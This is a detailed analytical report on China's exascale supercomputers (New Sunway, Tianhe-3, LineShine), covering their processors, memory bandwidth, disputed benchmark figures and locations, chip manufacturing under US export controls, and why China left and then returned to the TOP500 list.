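In both processor lines, computing speed grew faster than memory bandwidth. To reach its peak speed, the SW26010-Pro must perform about 360 operations on each eight-byte FP64 number it fetches from memory. The HPL benchmark allows that much reuse, but many simulations perform only one or two operations per number. Liu and colleagues call New Sunway's memory "relatively modest", and *Towards Exascale Computation for Turbomachinery Flows* (2023) identifies bandwidth as a possible bottleneck even for a method chosen to reduce data movement.

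The MT-3000's figure is the least certain. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (Lu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole chip's actual bandwidth at about 120 gigabytes per second. The Next Platform gives 204 gigabytes per second for each of the four clusters. The chip uses ordinary DDR4 server memory, and eight fast channels of it would supply about 204 in total, so 204 is probably the whole chip's peak. At that bandwidth, the chip would need 57 operations per byte, still more than the SW26010-Pro.

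In their work on running language models, Lu and colleagues calculated that one MT-3000 cluster needs 135 FP32 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. A program that cuts its matrices into blocks that fit in the memory beside the cores performs about 15. By their formula, the cluster would then run at about 11 percent of its peak, even on matrix multiplication, which suits such chips best.

To improve performance, they passed the data through a larger memory shared by the whole cluster and sent a single copy of each block to many cores at once. They also overlapped copying with calculation and wrote the innermost steps in assembly language, which specifies the processor's instructions one by one. Their best FP16 routines reached 70 percent of a cluster's peak speed. Nvidia's V100S, a GPU first sold several years earlier, has about four times the MT-3000's FP16 speed and more than nine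 times its bandwidth, so a programmer has to do much less to keep it supplied with data.

Sunway programs show a similar spread. Liu and colleagues simulated a quantum circuit on 107,520 nodes and sustained 1.2 exaflops in FP32, about 80 percent of peak. Their program consisted mostly of dense multiplications, and they designed it to reuse data heavily. *Lifetime-based Optimization for Simulating Quantum Circuits on a New Sunway Supercomputer* (2022) reports that a core group reads main memory at 51 gigabytes per second, while its cores can exchange data with each other at more than 800, a difference that such programs exploit. *Kilometer-Level Coupled Modeling Using 40 Million Cores* puts the rate between cores lower, at 460.

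A more varied program runs less efficiently. Guo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy*, simulated burning methane and oxygen on 98,304 New Sunway nodes. Their program sustained 32 percent of peak in FP32 and 22 percent when they moved its neural networks to FP16. The fluid equations stayed in FP64 and involved sparse matrices, which offer little data reuse. The Japanese machine Fugaku handled these equations most efficiently, which Guo and colleagues attribute to its high memory bandwidth.

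Besides memory, the program had a problem with GELU, a function its neural networks use. New Sunway has no special circuits to calculate GELU, which took up 48 percent of the running time before tuning. The developers replaced the calculation with a table of precomputed values. All their changes together made the program 7.3 times faster on New Sunway, so simply porting the old code would have left most of the machine's capacity unused.

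Each research group has to do this work itself. Dongarra said in *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022) that Chinese teams had to rewrite applications that ran on earlier machines with Western technology. He expected them to succeed, though it might take a long time. The published results support him, but they come from specialist teams working on a few prominent programs, so they are weaker evidence of how well ordinary users do.

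### How large are Tianhe-3 and New Sunway, and where are they?

The builders submitted neither machine to the TOP500, so every HPL score for them is second-hand. The Next Platform published the first reports in 2021, relying on one unnamed American source, as Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese Supercomputers Break Exascale Barrier* points out. That source dated both HPL runs to March 2021, according to *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* FOSSlife's *Fugaku Retains Official #1 Spot on TOP500* reports that Kahaner presented his own figures later that year. The latest estimates are in Morgan's *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (2026). Morgan co-edits The Next Platform, so his estimates are not independent of its 2021 reports.

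| Machine | Source | Site | FP64 peak (exaflops) | HPL (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Sunway | Kahaner, in FOSSlife | not given | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| New Sunway | The Next Platform, 2024 | Wuxi | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| New Sunway | Morgan | Qingdao | not given | 1.22 |
| New Sunway | Han and colleagues | not given | 1.5 | not given |
| Tianhe-3 | Kahaner, in FOSSlife | Tianjin | 1.7 | just over 1.3 |
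| Tianhe-3 | The Next Platform, 2024 | Guangzhou | 2.05 | 1.57 |
| Tianhe-3 | Morgan | Guangzhou | 2.05 | 1.57 |
| Tianhe-3 | Han and colleagues | not given | 1.6 | not given |

Morgan's article actually prints New Sunway's score as 1.22 petaflops, an obvious slip for exaflops.

New Sunway's size is fairly well established. Liu and colleagues used 107,520 nodes in a single run in 2021, and Han and colleagues give the same total. Guo and colleagues give 102,400, about 5 percent fewer. With 107,520 chips, the peak is about 1.5 exaflops, whichever chip speed one uses. The two HPL estimates both imply a utilization of 81 percent, so they are more consistent than they seem. Kahaner's lower figures would fit a run on about 94,000 nodes, perhaps before the machine was complete. If New Sunway were only as efficient as TaihuLight, at 74 percent, the full machine would score about 1.1 exaflops. There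 is no official result, but a score of 1.1 to 1.2 exaflops therefore seems reasonable.

The Next Platform said it had a hunch that New Sunway might extend to 163,840 nodes and 2.3 exaflops, but no published run comes close to that size.

The size and peak speed of Tianhe-3 are less certain. Han and colleagues give "more than 110,000 nodes", 11.5 teraflops per node and a peak of 1.6 exaflops, but at that speed per node, the peak would require about 139,000 nodes. If Tianhe-3 has only slightly more than 110,000, its peak is nearer 1.3 exaflops. Han and colleagues ran their program on 8,192 nodes, so their experiment does not show how many the machine has.

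The Next Platform's estimate of 160,000 chips is also poorly supported. The publication worked backward from rumoured speeds, treated the MT-3000's 11.6 teraflops as an HPL result, and raised the peak to 12.87. But 11.6 teraflops was almost certainly the correct peak. The chip's designers reported a peak of nearly 12 petaflops for their prototype, and 1,024 chips at 11.6 teraflops make 11.9 petaflops. At that peak, a 2.05-exaflop machine would need about 177,000 chips, far above Han and colleagues' minimum.

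The 1.57-exaflop score could still be right if the university expanded the machine after 2021, as Morgan says it did. Both pairs of estimates for Tianhe-3 give a utilization of about 77 percent. That is plausible, because the designers reported 80 percent or a little more for the prototype and expected about 75 percent for a system of 100 cabinets. Morgan attributes the 2021 score to the older Matrix-2000+ accelerators, but Fang and colleagues wrote in October 2022 that their MT-3000 software was already in use on an exascale prototype.

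Sources probably disagree about Tianhe-3's site because there are two different machines. In December 2023 the Guangzhou center unveiled Tianhe Xingyi, which The Next Platform concluded was Tianhe-3. The reference page *Tianhe-3* also treats them as one machine and says it was upgraded in 2025. But The Next Platform also quotes a Chinese procurement notice from earlier in 2023 stating that only the Tianjin center offered MT-3000 nodes. The notice describes a "new generation" Tianhe system in Tianjin that included an exascale test machine.

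Chinese reports said that Xingyi doubled the performance of Tianhe-2. Twice the peak of the upgraded Tianhe-2 would be about 200 petaflops, a tenth of The Next Platform's estimate for Tianhe-3. The Next Platform suspected a translation error, but both the notice and the reported speed would make sense if Xingyi were a smaller, separate machine in Guangzhou. On this evidence, Tianhe-3 is more likely to be in Tianjin.

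New Sunway's location is less certain. The Next Platform placed it at the Wuxi center in 2022 and 2024, but Morgan now says it is in Qingdao, a port in Shandong province. Several members of Liu's team work at the Wuxi center, which shows that the center's staff use the machine but doesn't establish where it is.

Both machines probably cost a lot to run. Tom's Hardware reported that one of them draws about 35 megawatts. That is close to the roughly 33 megawatts that TOP500 calculated an exaflop would take, based on the target of 30 gigaflops per watt in Qian's 2018 talk.

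### Who makes the chips?

The designers have said little about manufacturing. HPCwire reported in 2017 that the defense university claimed the Matrix-2000 was made in China but did not want to disclose the process. The Next Platform gave the most specific account of the later chips. It reported in 2022, without naming a source, that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Chinese contract manufacturer, made the SW26010 on a 28-nanometer process and the SW26010-Pro on a 14-nanometer one. Smaller numbers denote newer processes, which fit more circuits into the same area.

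There are only guesses about who manufactures the MT-3000 and with what process. The Next Platform thought SMIC probably made it on a 14-nanometer process, but did not rule out 10 or 7 nanometers. It pointed out that the university could accept a high rate of defective chips if it cared little about cost and needed only tens of thousands of good ones. Han and colleagues do not name a manufacturer for either Hygon chip in their description of ORISE.

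Phytium relied on TSMC to make its chips. After Phytium was listed in 2021, TSMC could legally continue without a US licence until the Entity List's footnote 4 took effect in October 2022. TSMC could have voluntarily stopped supplying Phytium earlier, so that date does not establish when deliveries ended.

Losing TSMC probably mattered more to Phytium's server business than to Tianhe-3. According to Fang and colleagues, the MT-3000 used in Tianhe-3 has 16 CPU cores of its own to run the operating system, so a node needs no separate Phytium processor. This contradicts Morgan's description of the machine as a combination of Phytium CPUs and MT-3000 accelerators.

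If the March 2021 date for the HPL runs is right, the manufacturers had delivered most of the chips for both exascale machines before the April listings. Liu and colleagues' run confirms that New Sunway had at least 107,520 working processors by the autumn. Production may have been harder to sustain under the October 2022 rules, which also restricted supplies to Chinese 14-nanometer plants.

Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* includes an unnamed machine from 2023 with an HPL score of 488 petaflops and 15,974,400 cores. That core count equals the number of processors in TaihuLight (40,960) multiplied by the number of cores in an SW26010-Pro (390). The machine's peak performance works out to 15.1 teraflops per chip, slightly above the SW26010-Pro's, so it may use a faster version of that chip. If it does, the Sunway builders were still able to get tens of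 thousands of processors for a system that started up in 2023, though the manufacturer may have made some of them before the new rules.

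## Why did China stop submitting new machines to the TOP500, and why did it return?

China's supercomputer builders have kept all their fastest machines except LineShine off the TOP500 since 2021. The best-supported explanation is fear of drawing more American sanctions, although no ban on submissions has become public. Chinese companies also stopped entering their smaller machines, mostly by 2023, and for them a loss of interest may matter as much as sanctions. LineShine's entry in June 2026 looks like a decision about one machine, because the older exascale systems are still missing from the list.

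### What stopped, and when

The number of Chinese systems on the TOP500 peaked in November 2019 at 227, almost half the list. Seven years later China had 18, the seventh most of any country.

| List | Chinese systems | US systems |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 227 | 118 |
| June 2022 | 173 | 126 |
| November 2022 | 162 | 126 |
| June 2023 | 134 | 150 |
| November 2023 | 104 | 161 |
| November 2024 | 63 | 173 |
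| June 2025 | 47 | 175 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 162 |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 |

Most of the figures up to 2023 come from TOP500's own announcements, including *ORNL's Exaflop Machine Frontier Keeps Top Spot* (2022) and *Frontier Remains Sole Exaflop Machine and Retains Top Spot*. The November 2024 count comes from Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers*, the June 2026 count from *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and the latest count from Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Other outlets' counts sometimes differ by one. *China ranks 1st in number of supercomputers* (Sun, 2019) reported 228 Chinese and 117 American systems at the peak.

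At the peak, the number of Chinese systems on the list made China look stronger than it was. According to TOP500, the 227 Chinese systems supplied 31.9 percent of the list's combined speed, while the 118 American ones supplied 37.8 percent, so the average American system was about 2.3 times as fast. Some entries were hardly supercomputers in the usual sense. The Next Platform complained in 2023 that two manufacturers, the American company HPE and the Chinese company Lenovo, were dividing the clusters of cloud and telecom companies into pieces big enough to dominate the middle third of the list. It added that IBM had done the same in the 2000s.

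The last new Chinese flagship result near the top of the list was from the upgraded Tianhe-2, known as Tianhe-2A, in June 2018. The next candidates, New Sunway and Tianhe-3, reportedly ran HPL in March 2021, but neither appeared on the list. Either would have easily taken first place that June. Japan's Fugaku led with 442 petaflops, and even the lowest estimate for New Sunway, 1.05 exaflops, is more than twice that. In June 2022 China's best entries were still TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A, in sixth and ninth place, and by November 2024 they had fallen to 15th and 24th.

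Sources disagree about when China stopped because it stopped submitting flagship machines before ordinary ones. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* dates the halt to around 2021, which is right for the flagships. Reuters dates it to 2023, which fits the ordinary entries better. China's count fell by an average of 11 per list between November 2019 and June 2022, but by 28 and then 30 on the two lists of 2023. TechSpot reported in mid-2023 that China had added one system that year.

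Reuters also called LineShine China's first listing in three years. That could be true only of new entries, because older Chinese systems never left the list.

China's count can fall without anyone withdrawing a machine, because the TOP500 keeps only the 500 fastest systems submitted and an old one drops off when enough faster ones arrive. The Russian outlet ServerNews reported in *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) that the slowest system on the November 2026 list ran at 2.857 petaflops, up from 2.662 in June. Only 27 systems were new, so 27 others dropped off. China's total fell by 12 even though it added at least one machine, so at least 13 of the 27 departures were Chinese. In June, China had held only 6 percent of the list.

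### China's own ranking

China also has a domestic Top 100, which ranks machines by the same HPL test. Its organizers presented the 2023 edition at a Chinese supercomputing conference. Many of the machines were not on the TOP500, and none was exascale, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List*.

The domestic list does not identify some of the fastest systems. An entry may give a machine's score and number of cores but describe its host only as "a network company." Older machines that outsiders already know about keep their names. In the 2024 edition, Tianhe-2A ranked sixth, listed with its Guangzhou site and score of 61.4 petaflops, according to Data Center Dynamics. TaihuLight was the only faster Chinese machine on the TOP500 at the time, so the domestic list's organizers were acknowledging four others that nobody had submitted abroad.

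Although the 488-petaflop system from 2023 is unnamed, its core count suggests that it uses Sunway processors. But inferring a machine's processors from its core count can mislead. The TOP500 lists Tianhe-2A with 427,008 cores, which is exactly the number in its 35,584 12-core Intel Xeons and leaves out the Chinese accelerators that did nearly all the arithmetic.

The 2024 edition of China's domestic list contained no new systems. Only the combined performance changed, which Tom's Hardware attributed to minor upgrades. The site said operators were probably withholding their newest machines on purpose. If so, they had become wary of disclosing systems even there, although the list allows anonymous entries.

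### Why the builders stayed away

Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the TOP500, has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted to submit results, according to Tom's Hardware. This is the most direct testimony, but his account of the reason is second-hand, and he has not named the researchers.

In June 2022, a Chinese scientist involved in the work gave a similar account to the South China Morning Post (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*), saying that research institutions had "halted indefinitely" their reports to the TOP500 because of trade frictions with the United States. The scientist was not authorized to speak to the press and stayed anonymous. The science ministry did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

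Neither account specifies who gave the instruction or whether there was a written one. The Next Platform reasoned that the government probably had the final say because it had paid billions of dollars for the machines. In *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, Zhou Yu, a Vassar College professor who studies Chinese technology, was more cautious. She said it was unclear whether there was a top-down command, since some Chinese universities still sent data to international ranking bodies.

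Different organizations built New Sunway and Tianhe-3, but both machines stayed off the TOP500. This is weak evidence that the organizations received the same instruction or shared the same fear. At least one new Chinese system still entered the list in 2023, so any instruction from 2021 probably covered the state flagships rather than every Chinese system.

Fear of sanctions is the best-supported underlying motive. In 2022 the Global Times, a nationalist Communist Party newspaper, warned that the US might blacklist Chinese companies that did well on the TOP500. After attending a workshop in Beijing, Dongarra similarly speculated to Ling, in *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, that having the world's top machine could lead Washington to further restrict China's access to technology. He repeated this to the Wall Street Journal in July 2024, according to Asia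 Financial. The Global Times responded to the Journal's article with an editorial, *Supercomputing becoming a 'covert war?'* (2024), that blamed American "tech terrorism" for the secrecy.

The history of the Entity List makes this fear reasonable. The 2015 listings named two machines that had led the TOP500, and the April 2021 listings came weeks after the reported HPL runs and before the June ranking. If the builders were still deciding whether to submit, the April listings gave them a strong reason not to.

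They also risked losing access to Taiwanese factories, which listed designers could still use until October 2022. Withholding new machines from the TOP500 did not protect that access for long. No one can know whether a Chinese machine in first place would have brought the October 2022 controls sooner.

Research teams described the machines in papers submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, and specialists could learn a good deal about the hardware from them. But the papers did not put China above the United States in a ranking that newspapers around the world report twice a year. This fits an effort to avoid political attention much better than an effort to keep the computers secret.

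Chinese centers may also have stopped submitting machines to protect their suppliers. *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* noted in 2022 that people in the industry were asking whether Chinese supercomputers used chips from TSMC. A TOP500 entry includes the processor, core count and network, and often the power draw, which can help an engineer guess how advanced the manufacturing is. However, keeping suppliers secret would not by itself have required staying off the list, because a center can enter without saying who made its chips. When the Shenzhen center entered LineShine in 2026, it named neither the processor's designer nor the factory that made it.

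Loss of interest is a weak explanation for the flagships' absence from the list. Their builders gave up an almost certain first place, and Dongarra found Chinese scientists "quite proud" of the machines. He told Ling that the Chinese had not run the benchmarks, which would suggest indifference, but this conflicts with reports of HPL runs in 2021. In 2024 he said only that they "just have not submitted the results", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*.

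Declining interest in the list is a better explanation for the companies. A cloud provider gains little from an HPL score, and the shortage of new entries in 2026 shows that interest is falling outside China too. Sanctions probably contributed. *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions* (Hsiao) notes that the steep fall in Chinese entries after June 2023 coincided with the US blacklisting of Inspur, a major supercomputer manufacturer, in March 2023. Customers and manufacturers may well have decided that publicity was no longer worth the risk. But the count was already falling before then, and Inspur's blacklisting cannot explain why two exascale machines were missing in 2021.

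### The return in June 2026

LineShine entered the TOP500 at number one on June 23, 2026. The entry credits the machine to the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center and places it at the national center in Shenzhen. LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, collected the award in Hamburg, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). Shenzhen Government Online notes that she directs both the Guangzhou and Shenzhen centers.

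It is not publicly known who approved the submission. China had already unveiled the machine on April 27, so the submission was not a leak or the act of a careless engineer. The head of two state centers is also very unlikely to have accepted the award abroad without official consent.

Tom's Hardware mentions a report that LineShine's developers used no public funding, and suggests that this made disclosure less politically sensitive. This is somewhat plausible, because a privately financed machine might need fewer approvals if the government's money gave it the final say over the earlier ones. But Tom's Hardware does not give the report's source, and "public funding" might refer only to central government grants. The machine is also in a state center, so the funding claim needs better evidence before it can explain much.

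Addison Snell, who runs the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters he was surprised that China "submitted" LineShine and "want recognition for it", but not by the machine's rank. Reuters reported that experts saw the entry as a bid for recognition of China's chip design. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California was more critical, saying that China wanted to persuade the world that export controls were useless and hoped people would ignore the details.

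Chinese state media have openly made much the same case. *Chinese supercomputer returns to the world's top spot, sending multiple signals* (Global Times, 2026) emphasized that LineShine had won despite "layer upon layer of restrictions" and that its chips, storage, network and cooling were all Chinese. When the machine kept first place in November, *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (People's Daily, 2026) again presented it as proof of self-reliance. Both articles appeared after the decision to submit, so they may not give the original reason, but they show how Beijing wanted to use the result.

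The message also reached at least one influential person, Dongarra, who told Ling that China could develop technology as good as what already exists, or maybe better, despite the controls (*China's LineShine beats US El Capitan in Top500 supercomputer rankings*, 2026).

The risk of submitting had probably also fallen. The Shenzhen center was already on the Entity List, and its listing included the builder's name as an alias. The TOP500 submission did not name the chip's designer or manufacturer, so it identified no new organization for Washington to sanction. The trade truce between the two governments may have helped too, though nobody involved has connected it with the decision to submit.

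China still discloses its systems selectively. According to TOP500, the list of November 16, 2026, contained no other large new system from China. Age is not a good reason for the absence of New Sunway and Tianhe-3, because New Sunway, at 1.1 to 1.2 exaflops, would still rank fourth, ahead of Aurora, and published estimates would put Tianhe-3 third or fourth. However, neither could take first place, and a Tianhe entry would also draw attention to a military university. Both facts fit the idea that China returned to advertise a particular success.

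In November, the state-owned operator China Telecom entered a cloud system called CTyun HPC, which uses Hygon processors and accelerators from the Chinese company MetaX. According to ServerNews, the last new system with Hygon chips had appeared on the list in November 2018, seven months before the United States blacklisted Hygon. China Telecom named its chip suppliers, unlike the Shenzhen center.

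## What is LineShine, and what does it show about the export controls?

LineShine is a CPU-only supercomputer with more than 45,000 processors, and its 2.198 exaflops on HPL is the highest score in the TOP500's history. It shows that the export controls did not stop a listed center from building a world-leading machine for scientific simulation. It is much weaker evidence about the controls' effect on AI, because its processors gain little speed at low precision and have little fast memory. The builders have not disclosed who designed or manufactured the processors, so outsiders cannot check how much of the machine's technology is Chinese.

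The TOP500 entry lists 13,789,440 cores. Each LX2 processor has 304 cores and each node has two processors, so the HPL run used exactly 22,680 nodes. The complete machine may be slightly larger. Glenn K. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, inferred 184 frames of 128 nodes, or 23,552 nodes in all, from a network diagram that chief designer Lu Yutong showed in Hamburg in June. Peddie, in *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs*, gives a total of 47,000 processors, which fits Lockwood's count. In April 2026, *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) gave the full machine as 20,480 nodes. The center may have kept adding nodes during the spring, or it may hold some in reserve.

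Dongarra dates the start of hardware development to 2023, and the TOP500 entry lists 2025 as the installation year. In January 2026, three months before China unveiled LineShine, *Matrix-PIC* (Rao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reported plasma simulations on an LX2 system.

### How the processor calculates

The LX2 uses Armv9, an instruction set from the British company Arm. The processor has two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package. Each die has 152 cores, grouped in clusters of 38 that share a cache. Each core has a matrix unit, which multiplies blocks of numbers, and a more flexible vector unit, which works on rows of numbers. The LX2 has no separate accelerator, unlike El Capitan and most other leading machines, where accelerator circuits do nearly all the arithmetic. Morgan compares the LX2 to a combined CPU and GPU without the graphics.

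The matrix unit builds up its answer from outer products. To multiply two FP64 matrices, a core repeats these steps:

1. It loads eight numbers from a column of the first matrix and eight from a row of the second.
2. It multiplies each number in the column by each number in the row, which gives 64 products in an eight-by-eight grid.
3. It adds the products to 64 running totals that stay inside the core.
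4. It moves on to the next column and row. After the last pair, the running totals are a finished block of the answer.

Each round reads only 16 numbers but performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions, for a total of 128 operations. At 128 operations per clock cycle and 1.55 GHz, a processor's 304 cores reach 60.3 teraflops, and 45,360 processors reach the 2.736 exaflops that the TOP500 lists as LineShine's peak. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU*, put the matrix unit's peak at about four times the vector unit's. A program that doesn't use the matrix units can therefore reach only about a quarter of LineShine's peak.

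Many programs don't naturally consist of large matrix multiplications. Wang and colleagues adapted SPECFEM3D, a widely used earthquake simulator whose matrices can be as small as five by five. A single matrix that small would leave most of the grid empty, so they packed several together. With other changes, this made the program four to six times as fast as the original. Rao and colleagues recast one step of a plasma simulation as outer products. That step ran 8.7 times as fast as the original, but only twice as fast as their best version for the vector unit. The complete simulation ran up to 2.63 times as fast in a complex case and 1.19 times as fast in a simple one.

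### Two kinds of memory

Each LX2 has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the processor package that can deliver about 4 terabytes per second. It also has 256 gigabytes of ordinary server memory outside the package. *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured speed of 125 gigabytes per second for the ordinary memory. Lockwood takes this to be the speed for each die, in which case the whole processor would read ordinary memory at about a sixteenth of the HBM's speed.

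HBM largely solves the main problem of the earlier Chinese processors, which was that their memory was too slow for their computing speed. To reach its FP64 peak, the LX2 must perform about 15 operations for each byte it fetches from HBM. The figure is 45 for the SW26010-Pro in New Sunway and 14 for Nvidia's H200 accelerator, a version of the H100 with more memory. However, the LX2 must perform about 240 operations per byte when it fetches data from ordinary memory.

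The fast memory is also divided into small pieces, with just 4 gigabytes of HBM beside each cluster of 38 cores. Speed falls sharply with distance. Zhang and colleagues measured 450 gigabytes per second from a cluster's own HBM, 230 from another cluster's on the same die, 170 from the other die and 45 from the node's other processor. Reading HBM on the other processor is slower than reading the ordinary memory nearby. Programmers therefore often run one process on each cluster and keep its data in that cluster's HBM, as in *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026). A copying engine on each die can fetch the next block of data from ordinary memory while the cores work on the current one. Programs can also let the hardware manage HBM as a cache.

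The HPL run shows how the two kinds of memory work together. It solved a system of linear equations with 37,647,359 unknowns, whose coefficients take up 11.3 petabytes. The nodes had only about 1.5 petabytes of HBM in total, so most of the coefficients must have been in ordinary memory. LineShine still sustained 80 percent of its peak speed, because HPL uses each number many times after fetching it.

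### The LingQi network

Each node can exchange 200 gigabytes per second with the rest of the machine through LingQi, the center's own network. According to *CerebroSim* (2026), the network circuits are inside the LX2 package and can read both kinds of memory directly. LingQi connects each node to two separate fat trees, in which small switches near the nodes link to larger groups of switches above them. A node can spread its traffic over both trees.

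The trees have four layers of switches. In Lockwood's reconstruction, the lower two are in the same frame as the nodes, so messages between neighbors travel over short copper cables. Messages to other frames go through optical cables to central network cabinets, then back down. A switch sends data only when the next one has signalled that it has room, so congestion doesn't cause data loss.

Optical connections are expensive, and LingQi uses them in only one of its four layers. Capacity also shrinks toward the top of the tree. Half the nodes would need about 18 petabits per second to send data to the other half at full speed, but Dongarra's June 2026 report gives the network's capacity between two halves as at least 3.5 petabits per second. This will hardly slow programs that mostly exchange data with nearby nodes, but it may delay those in which every node sends data to every other. Lockwood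 thinks the whole network could use simple switches with 32 ports of 100 gigabits each, which Chinese factories should easily be able to make.

### LineShine's scores

The table compares LineShine with El Capitan and Frontier, which entered service in 2022 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The benchmark scores come from TOP500, and the power figures come from an August lecture, *Growing Up at Argonne National Laboratory* (Dongarra, 2026).

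| Measure | LineShine | El Capitan | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL (exaflops) | 2.198 | 1.809 | 1.353 |
| HPCG (petaflops) | 22.0 | 17.4 | 14.1 |
| HPL-MxP (exaflops) | 7.92 | 16.7 | 11.4 |
| HPL-MxP score divided by HPL score | 3.6 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Power during HPL (megawatts) | 42.2 | 29.7 | 24.6 |
| HPL gigaflops per watt | 52.1 | 60.9 | 55.0 |

LineShine ranks first on HPL and HPCG and fourth on HPL-MxP. The HPL run took about four and a half hours and used roughly 190 megawatt-hours of electricity. The power measurement is level 1, the least rigorous of the three levels the TOP500 accepts, so small differences in efficiency may not be meaningful.

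LineShine's HPCG score is only 0.8 percent of its peak, which is normal for a machine of this kind. Fugaku, whose memory has to supply data for much less arithmetic, reaches 3 percent. Some real programs on LineShine run at a similar fraction of peak. According to Dongarra's June report, the CerebroSim program simulated a brain of 86 billion neurons on 18,432 nodes at 24.4 petaflops, about 1 percent of those nodes' FP64 peak. CerebroSim was one of 14 entries for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes that used LineShine, and six of the 14 became finalists.

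### Why low precision helps so little

TOP500 attributes LineShine's small gain on HPL-MxP to the lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. The LX2's matrix units can run FP16, but only four times as fast as FP64. Nvidia has devoted much more of its recent chips to low precision, as the peak speeds in Dongarra's lecture show.

| Chip | FP64 peak (teraflops) | FP16 peak (teraflops) | FP16 divided by FP64 |
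|---|---|---|---|
| LX2 | 60.3 | 241 | 4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| Nvidia B200 | 40 | 2,250 | 56 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 121 |

For simulation, the LX2 is close to an H200 and ahead of Nvidia's two newer chips on paper. For AI, it has about a quarter of an H200's arithmetic speed and a sixteenth of a Vera Rubin's.

The software accounts for only a small part of the weak result. The nodes in the benchmark runs have a combined FP16 peak of about 10.9 exaflops, so the HPL-MxP score of 7.92 exaflops is 72 percent of peak, compared with 80 percent on HPL. The chip's peak is four times as high at FP16 as at FP64, and the lower utilization on HPL-MxP reduces the gain over HPL to a factor of 3.6. Better programming could raise it to perhaps four, but a ninefold gain would require a different chip.

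JUPITER Booster, a German machine with Nvidia chips, has less than half of LineShine's HPL score but nearly the same HPL-MxP score. At the efficiency Dongarra lists for it, JUPITER Booster would draw about 16.5 megawatts on HPL, about 40 percent of LineShine's power.

LineShine's peak FP16 performance equals that of about 11,000 H100s. That would be a substantial AI cluster for a university, but it is about an eighteenth of what xAI's Colossus had in early 2025.

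### Who designed and made the LX2?

The TOP500 entry lists the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center as LineShine's manufacturer but doesn't identify who designed or made the chip. According to Dongarra's June report, the builders have not disclosed the processor's exact model, manufacturer or manufacturing process. They also haven't said where the HBM came from, and Lockwood believes that researchers deliberately leave its generation out of their papers. He assumes from its size and speed that it is HBM2e, an older type. Sun Yat-sen University credits Lu Yutong's team with developing the supercomputer, but the team may not have designed the processor.

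Huawei is the most likely designer or co-designer of the LX2 processor. Morgan writes that the Shenzhen center designed it with Huawei, and Peddie calls it Huawei's processor, but neither gives a source. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* also credits Huawei. That article lists 2.45 million cores for the machine, but its own figures multiply to 12.45 million, so it is not a reliable source on the hardware.

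The software is better evidence. The lattice gauge theory team used Huawei's BiSheng compiler and its Hyper MPI communication library on LineShine. The interatomic potentials team used KML, which Lockwood identifies as Huawei's mathematics library for its Kunpeng server processors. Huawei has also been working on a similar chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei preps new Kunpeng CPU with HBM* reports that Huawei added Linux support for an unannounced Kunpeng processor with HBM.

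This evidence is not conclusive, because different companies' Arm processors share an instruction set and a center could use Huawei's tools on another designer's chip. The TOP500 entry lists a different compiler and open-source libraries for the HPL run. Peddie reports that the first phase of the project included 100 Huawei Kunpeng servers, which could explain why Huawei's software was available. Phytium, the designer in Tianjin, also makes Arm server processors, so the instruction set alone does not distinguish Huawei from Phytium. The specialized Huawei libraries still make Huawei considerably more likely than Phytium to have designed the chip.

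The factory is harder to identify. The obvious candidate is the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, because Huawei and the Shenzhen center are both on the Entity List and TSMC would need a US licence to supply either. SMIC has also advanced well beyond the 14-nanometer process probably used for New Sunway's chips. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* notes that an earlier teardown had confirmed a newer SMIC process, N+3, in a Huawei phone. But a phone chip is small, so it doesn't show that SMIC used N+3 for a large server processor.

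Chips described as Chinese can also contain dies made elsewhere. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that Huawei was still using a stock of dies from TSMC for its Ascend AI chips. The LX2 could have a similar origin, though no public evidence shows that it does.

### Did the controls fail?

Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) called the controls ineffective and "a catalyst for innovation". Peddie, an American chip analyst, quoted Li Xiaoli, a Shenzhen science official, who claimed "complete self-reliance and controllability across the entire stack". Peddie himself concluded that the controls had not stopped China's supercomputing ambitions.

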